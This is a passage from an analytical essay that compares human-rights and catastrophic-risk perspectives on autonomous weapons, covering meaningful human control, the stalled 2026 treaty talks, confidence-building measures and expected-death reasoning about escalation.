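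Human Rights Watch adds that compassion restrains people from killing, and cites research by a former US Army Ranger who found that most soldiers strongly resist doing so. Much of the evidence for that finding comes from interviews by the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall during the Second World War, and later historians have seriously questioned his methods. But the argument requires only that people can sometimes show mercy. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the law's minimum standards would never exceed them.

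Critics reply that a death by artillery is no more dignified. A gunner may fire at a map reference several miles away without seeing the victims or considering them as individuals, yet the law permits this. Campaigners can answer that a person has at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time and can take responsibility for that decision. Human Rights Watch holds that dignity depends on how the decision is made as well as on its result.

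That answer separates artillery from a drone that hunts for people over a whole region for a month. It works less well for a drone that an officer sends to attack anyone in one trench during the next ten minutes, since the officer knows about as much as the gunner does. The dignity argument then depends on how specific a human decision has to be. Heyns's claim that the argument is overriding also implies rejecting machines even if they would kill 1,000 civilians in a war where soldiers would kill 2,000. Human Rights Watch thinks machines are very unlikely to be that good, but its reply leaves open what to do if they were.

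### Would the arguments survive perfect accuracy?

If a weapon always identified people correctly and never attacked anyone whom the law protects from direct attack, some of the objections would disappear, but others would remain or even grow stronger.

| Objection | Effect of perfect accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians by mistake | Disappears |
| Excessive harm to civilians near a target | Remains in part, because "excessive" is a value judgement |
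| Nobody responsible for unlawful errors | Mostly disappears, because there are far fewer errors |
| More errors about some groups | Disappears |
| Deliberate targeting of a group | Remains, and could become easier |
| Surveillance to collect data on people | Remains, and could increase |
| Treating people as data | Remains |
| A machine's decision violates dignity | Remains |

No sensor can measure whether ten civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military value of destroying a command post, and two experienced commanders might reasonably disagree. A machine could apply a threshold people had set, but those people would be making the judgement in advance, without knowing the circumstances of each attack.

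Accurate recognition could also make it easier to select victims by ethnicity, the danger Aguirre raised. Human Rights Watch further argues that developing and using weapons that can recognise people requires mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy.

The arguments about dignity and dehumanisation therefore remain intact, but they persuade only people who accept their moral premises. The arguments about errors don't depend on those premises, and for now much better evidence supports them. Better machines would gradually weaken the arguments about errors, so campaigners do not rely on them alone.

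### What human control would require

The campaigners' main demand is meaningful human control. The British group Article 36 describes this as control over when, where and how people use weapons, against whom or what, and with what effects. Human Rights Watch says that operators must understand the system, that the technology must be predictable and reliable and allow them to intervene, and that there must be limits on where the weapon operates, for how long and against which targets.

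Human supervision alone may not be enough. Heyns noted that a person may formally be able to override a machine but have too little time or information to do so. The officers said that the people who checked Lavender's results had the authority to reject a target but spent hardly any time judging it. There is no agreed standard for how much time or understanding a person needs to have meaningful control.

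Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons operating without meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulates other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends similar rules. It proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. Neither organisation wants to ban every automatic missile defence.

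A ban on targeting people might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had probably aimed at propane tanks. Limits on where such drones can operate, or a ban on using them near civilians, would be more relevant. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armies have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. It warns that armies are now loosening these restrictions.

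American policy may also be moving away from the campaigners' demand. In 2012 the Pentagon required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Heyns praised the policy as a form of moratorium. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Hegseth's January memorandum apparently removed this requirement.

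### The treaty talks

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause". In 2014 the talks moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

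Campaigners have long complained about this forum. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the UN General Assembly because it includes every member state and can consider human rights and security more fully. At least two dozen states outside the convention attended the Assembly's May 2025 meeting on autonomous weapons. The Assembly can also vote, so a few military powers could not block negotiations.

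The convention's expert group finished its latest round of work in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the group's final text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress states had made. On 12 November, just before the convention's review conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

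The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement. As a compromise, the 128 members told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding until the draft was complete.

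Most of the governments that took a position wanted a binding treaty or were willing to consider one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In 2025 Human Rights Watch had counted at least 129 countries calling for a treaty, probably including some that did not speak in Geneva or do not belong to the convention.

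Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the compromise would delay a ban on weapons that target people. The experts now have a deadline and a text to write, which is some progress. But the consensus rule will still apply when they finish, so the United States or Russia could again refuse to make the rules binding.

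States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both treaties.

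## Where the two approaches agree and where they conflict

A treaty that the United States, Russia and China refused to join could still protect many people from autonomous weapons, because its members would stop using and selling them. It would do very little to prevent a nuclear war between the countries that stayed out. The treaty's value therefore depends on which harm one most wants to prevent.

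### What each approach counts

Human-rights organisations consider an unlawful killing equally wrong whether the war then spreads or ends the next day. Catastrophic-risk researchers give the killing weight mainly if it makes a larger war more likely. Most of them would also call it wrong, but they are deciding where limited money and effort can do the most good.

The two groups also rely on different evidence. Human-rights investigators interview witnesses, study strikes and examine software, and one well-documented case is enough to establish that a wrong took place. Catastrophic-risk researchers have no nuclear war between great powers to study, so they use near misses, war games, models and estimates. Some humanitarians distrust such reasoning when applied to killing. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) objects that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure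 the real decision, and says that killing by machine crosses a moral line.

The two groups share many worries, including Heyns's fear of more frequent wars. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants a treaty that covers human rights, and its members have also published on escalation at machine speed. Garcia, writing about global catastrophe, asks for legal accountability and respect for human dignity as well as confidence-building measures. Both groups worry about officers who approve a machine's output without checking it, and about software that fails in conditions nobody tested.

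Both approaches also lost something in the text that the UN expert group finished in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out ethical considerations, which mattered mainly to campaigners. It also leaves out the design and development of weapons, and their predictability and reliability, which even someone who cared only about accidental war would have wanted to keep.

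### Five systems judged by both standards

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and each would change with how an army used the system.

| System | Wrong to individuals | Effect on the chance of catastrophe | Place in the treaty campaigners want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts individuals | Severe | Usually small | Banned |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Serious if the officer barely checks | Moderate, and higher in a war between nuclear powers | Probably outside it |
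| Missile-warning classifier | None directly | Potentially the largest of the five | Outside it |
| Unarmed drone that trails submarines | None directly | Large if it works, or if a rival thinks it does | Outside it |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Small | Small, and possibly a reduction | Regulated |

Drones that hunt individuals give campaigners their clearest case. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face and fires. It also cites a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus of a 75% chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. Deaths on that scale would be urgent for a human-rights organisation but would add very little to a calculation about nuclear war. The exception is the assassination of a head of state, which could start a crisis between nuclear powers.

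People on both sides worry about software that proposes targets. Human Rights Watch has documented its use in Gaza, and Garcia includes it among the catastrophic risks of 2026 because it shortens the time for human judgement. Yet the Future of Life Institute, which fears both kinds of harm, would allow it. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, counts support for human decisions among the acceptable uses of military AI because people keep control, but that is a weak assurance if an officer spends 20 seconds on each name.

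A missile-warning classifier sorts signals into real attacks and false alarms. It does not select people to kill, so the arguments about dignity and discrimination do not apply to it, but one serious mistake could contribute to a nuclear war. The submarine drone carries no weapon, so a human-rights lawyer would have little reason to examine it, but a state that thought it was about to lose its second-strike capability might put its missiles on higher alert.

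Aguirre writes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* that he knows of nobody who wants to ban automatic defences on ships. These defences fire at missiles, and the crew could die if they had to wait for a person's approval. They can make fatal mistakes, as American Patriot batteries on land did in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. But if a ship survives an attack, its government also has less reason to retaliate.

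The two approaches can conflict when the same technology protects a whole country. Aguirre notes that very effective defences against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence. A rival whose missiles could no longer get through might build many more of them, or be tempted to fire before the defences were ready. From a human-rights standpoint, however, a machine that shields cities and kills no one seems entirely good.

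### A lawful weapon that makes nuclear war more likely

Suppose armies adopt a weapon that fully complies with the law of war and halves civilian deaths, but over 30 years adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The added risk is 0.001 × 1 billion, or a million expected deaths.

The number of lives the weapon saves depends on how many civilians would have died without it. Aguirre's critic put deaths in conflicts involving states at 87,000 a year. If half of those are civilians, about 1.3 million would die over the 30 years, and the weapon would save about 650,000 of them. That is fewer than the million expected deaths, so someone who adds up expected deaths should reject the weapon.

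But if the weapon added only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, the expected deaths would fall to 500,000 and the same person should accept it. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, which means the method is reliable only when the two totals are far apart.

A longtermist would also count the people who could live in the future. If one such war in a hundred destroyed humanity's future, the weapon would add one in 100,000 to existential risk. If ten trillion people could otherwise live in the future, the expected loss would be 100 million lives, more than 150 times the 650,000. This result depends mainly on the guess about how many people could exist.

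Campaigners would also reject the weapon if it targeted people, because the arguments from dignity do not depend on the weapon making mistakes. Someone who cared only about whether weapons comply with the law of war would have trouble objecting, and might even say that armies had a duty to use it. A human-rights lawyer could take the nuclear danger seriously too, but human-rights law has no settled way to weigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster against the lives of civilians who would otherwise die.

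The two approaches can reject the same weapon for unrelated reasons. If a weapon attacked only missile launchers and radars, under close human supervision, the treaty that campaigners want would allow it. Someone who adds up expected deaths would object to it as strongly as to a weapon without those limits, if both raised the risk of escalation equally.

### A weapon that wrongly kills a thousand people a year

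Suppose a weapon has no effect on escalation but wrongly kills a thousand people every year. From a human-rights standpoint, the army must stop using it regardless of any good done elsewhere, and the victims' families are entitled to an investigation and a remedy.

In Ord's formula, this weapon contributes nothing, because existential catastrophe is equally likely with or without it. A researcher who ranked problems only by existential risk would leave it to others. Someone who counted all expected deaths would include it but rank it low. The weapon's thousand deaths a year equal the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million annual chance of a war that kills a billion, and it would take a thousand years to match the million expected deaths in the previous example. A donor who believed a grant could cut the annual chance of nuclear war by two in a million would therefore make that grant before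 funding a campaign against the weapon.

Many people will find this conclusion repellent, but it concerns only where to spend money, and the donor can still believe that the weapon should be illegal. A better objection is that the other grant's effect can't be observed. If a campaign took the weapon out of service, anyone could see that the killings had stopped, but nobody could ever tell whether the other grant had changed the chance of war by two in a million or not at all. The donor should discount that grant heavily for this reason, though there is no formula for how much.

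### A treaty or confidence-building measures

Founders Pledge gives donors two principles that follow from counting probabilities. The first is to concentrate on strategic risks, such as effects on nuclear stability. The second is to work with the states most likely to build and use autonomous systems, perhaps starting with talks between two countries, instead of trying to include every government. Founders Pledge argues that a binding ban is not the most tractable solution and that confidence-building measures have a record of regulating technology that militaries find useful.

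To develop such measures, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, and another fund added the same amount. The money supported work on an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" and a 2023 workshop of officials, officers and AI experts. They discussed several possible measures:

- a hotline, and advance notice when either side sends autonomous craft into disputed areas
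- signals or markings that show how autonomous a craft is
- zones from which both sides keep autonomous systems out
- a public "shoot second" promise that armed systems will return fire but never fire first

The participants then played through a fictional crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030 to see how much these measures would help. The draft paper they discussed had found gaps in existing rules. For example, a 2014 understanding between the United States and China seems to exclude uncrewed craft from its definition of "military vessel".

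The project covered both remotely piloted and autonomous drones, because they differ in their software, which a rival can't check from a distance. Covering both makes sense for preventing accidental clashes, but it ignores the distinction that matters most to campaigners. Once a war has begun, a drone could also comply with the "shoot second" promise and still select whom to kill without human input.

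Stop Killer Robots (2026) wrote in August that "nothing less" than a move to negotiate a binding instrument would be acceptable that year, and urged willing states to go ahead if others refused. It also sees rule-making as a way to build confidence, so it does not see the two approaches as opposites. Aguirre agrees with campaigners that a treaty is needed, and thinks lesser measures would do little about most of the dangers.

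The main doubt about a treaty is whether anyone could check compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) adds that companies often develop AI's most important capabilities before regulators understand them. Jones replies that the Biological Weapons Convention has done more good than harm without an enforcement mechanism. But a treaty without enforcement does little to reassure a nuclear power that suspects its rival of cheating.

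The evidence for confidence-building measures is thin too. CNAS (2021) described them as "not a panacea", and they need agreement from governments that dislike limits. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration in February 2026. Founders Pledge is proud to have funded the US-China dialogues that preceded Biden and Xi's promise about nuclear launch, but the order of events does not prove that the dialogues caused the promise.

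Talks between the two governments have since moved slowly. In May 2026 they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Before that meeting, CNAS (2026) had urged President Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to let specialists from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations in detail.

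Governments do not have to choose between the two routes. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides the range of options officials are weighing, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. Some officials see these as steps towards binding rules, while others fear that modest results would prevent stronger ones. The instrument that states agreed in November to draft could still be binding or voluntary.

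Donors do have to choose which approach to fund. The treaty under discussion would not cover the missile-warning classifier or the submarine drone, the two systems in the table most directly connected to nuclear war. Donors who want to prevent nuclear war therefore have good reason to follow Founders Pledge, even though nobody has shown that its preferred measures work well. There is equally good reason to support the treaty campaign if a donor mainly wants to stop autonomous weapons from being used to attack people.

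### The Future of Life Institute's two arguments

The Future of Life Institute is unusual because it both works on threats to human survival and campaigns for the treaty. Its 2018 pledge, reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), makes the moral case that machines should not take lives when nobody will be culpable. It also makes a "powerful pragmatic argument" that the weapons would be destabilising.

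The Future of Life Institute still makes both kinds of argument. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark calls fully autonomous weapons an affront to "our dignity and liberty". He adds that even effective ones could fuel escalation and spread to terrorists, and so would threaten American national security. In September 2026 the Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the ICRC, among others. Ministers there called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

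Aguirre calls letting a machine decide to take a human life "a deep moral error", but says such concerns are "not foremost from the perspective of overall expected utility". The hope of setting a precedent for advanced AI helps to connect the moral concern with expected utility, and could make a treaty valuable to the Institute even if the weapons themselves were a minor danger.

The two arguments support different rules. The moral argument depends on whether a person decides to kill, so Jones exempts missile defence and decision support. The escalation argument would support limits on speed, unreliability and closeness to nuclear forces, and some of the systems Jones exempts would exceed those limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* partly addresses escalation by calling for a ban on highly unpredictable weapons, as well as on those that target people or escape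 meaningful human control. But the ban would not cover software that warns or advises a president, because it applies only to weapons.

The Institute calls for a ban, but Jones would accept national rules, reviews of new weapons and political declarations as steps towards a treaty. Founders Pledge could support most of those measures.

### What each side thinks the other misses

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp objected to the influence of strong longtermism, and their objection applies directly to weapons. If the far future dominates the calculation, a thousand people killed every year count for almost nothing. The philosopher Peter Singer warned that year that this outlook can make present problems seem negligible. The few people who supply the probabilities also gain great influence over whose deaths receive attention.

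In a related criticism, the AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* accuses AI safety research of silence about military AI that is already killing people. It also argues that future autonomous weapons may be built on today's systems, so checking those systems properly now would reduce later dangers too.

Researchers on catastrophic risk can reply that a nuclear war would kill people alive today, the only people included in Aguirre's calculation. Refusing to estimate a risk does not remove it, and in practice often means treating it as zero. As for the concern about crowding out victims, the two grants to CNAS totalled $200,000 and funded work that Founders Pledge thought the largest campaigning organisations were neglecting.

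These replies address the objection about future generations better than the one about speculative numbers. The lawful weapon became acceptable when its estimated effect on nuclear war fell from 0.1 to 0.05 points, and no evidence could show which figure is right. Such estimates can help decide which dangers deserve research, but they are far too uncertain to justify tolerating a known wrong.

The table of five systems supports that criticism of campaigners, because a rule about who decides to kill does not apply to a machine that tracks a submarine. Campaigners can answer that no organisation has to cover everything, and that arms control groups have worked on nuclear weapons for decades.

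Some groups already try to cover both. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* insists that humans alone must bear responsibility for using nuclear weapons. It also calls for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons and on automated battlefield command systems that operate in combat without continuous human supervision, which would cover some software that doesn't itself fire weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* also addresses military AI in general, not just autonomous weapons, and supports rules that ensure meaningful human control over the use of force.

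### Human control that would serve both aims

Final approval by a person serves neither aim well if that person cannot judge the machine's output. A better definition of human control would cover the information and time people have when they decide. A president would need to know which parts of a warning came from AI, and would need some evidence that did not depend on the same software and enough time to compare them. Similarly, an officer checking a proposed target needs more than 20 seconds, the reason the software selected this man, and confirmation from a separate source. Governments could write these requirements into nuclear procedures and targeting rules, and test whether officers can meet them under pressure.

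A ship's missile defence must fire before a person could judge each incoming missile. People can still control it by deciding beforehand where it may operate and what it may fire at, and by switching it off when friendly or civilian aircraft are near. Campaigners already accept this kind of control for weapons that attack objects in places without civilians.

The submarine drone is a harder case because it would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate even if an officer steered it, studied every sonar signal and understood the software perfectly. Reducing that danger would require limits on where such drones may go, like the zones discussed at the CNAS workshop. A navy that had learned to follow its rival's submarines would be reluctant to accept those limits.
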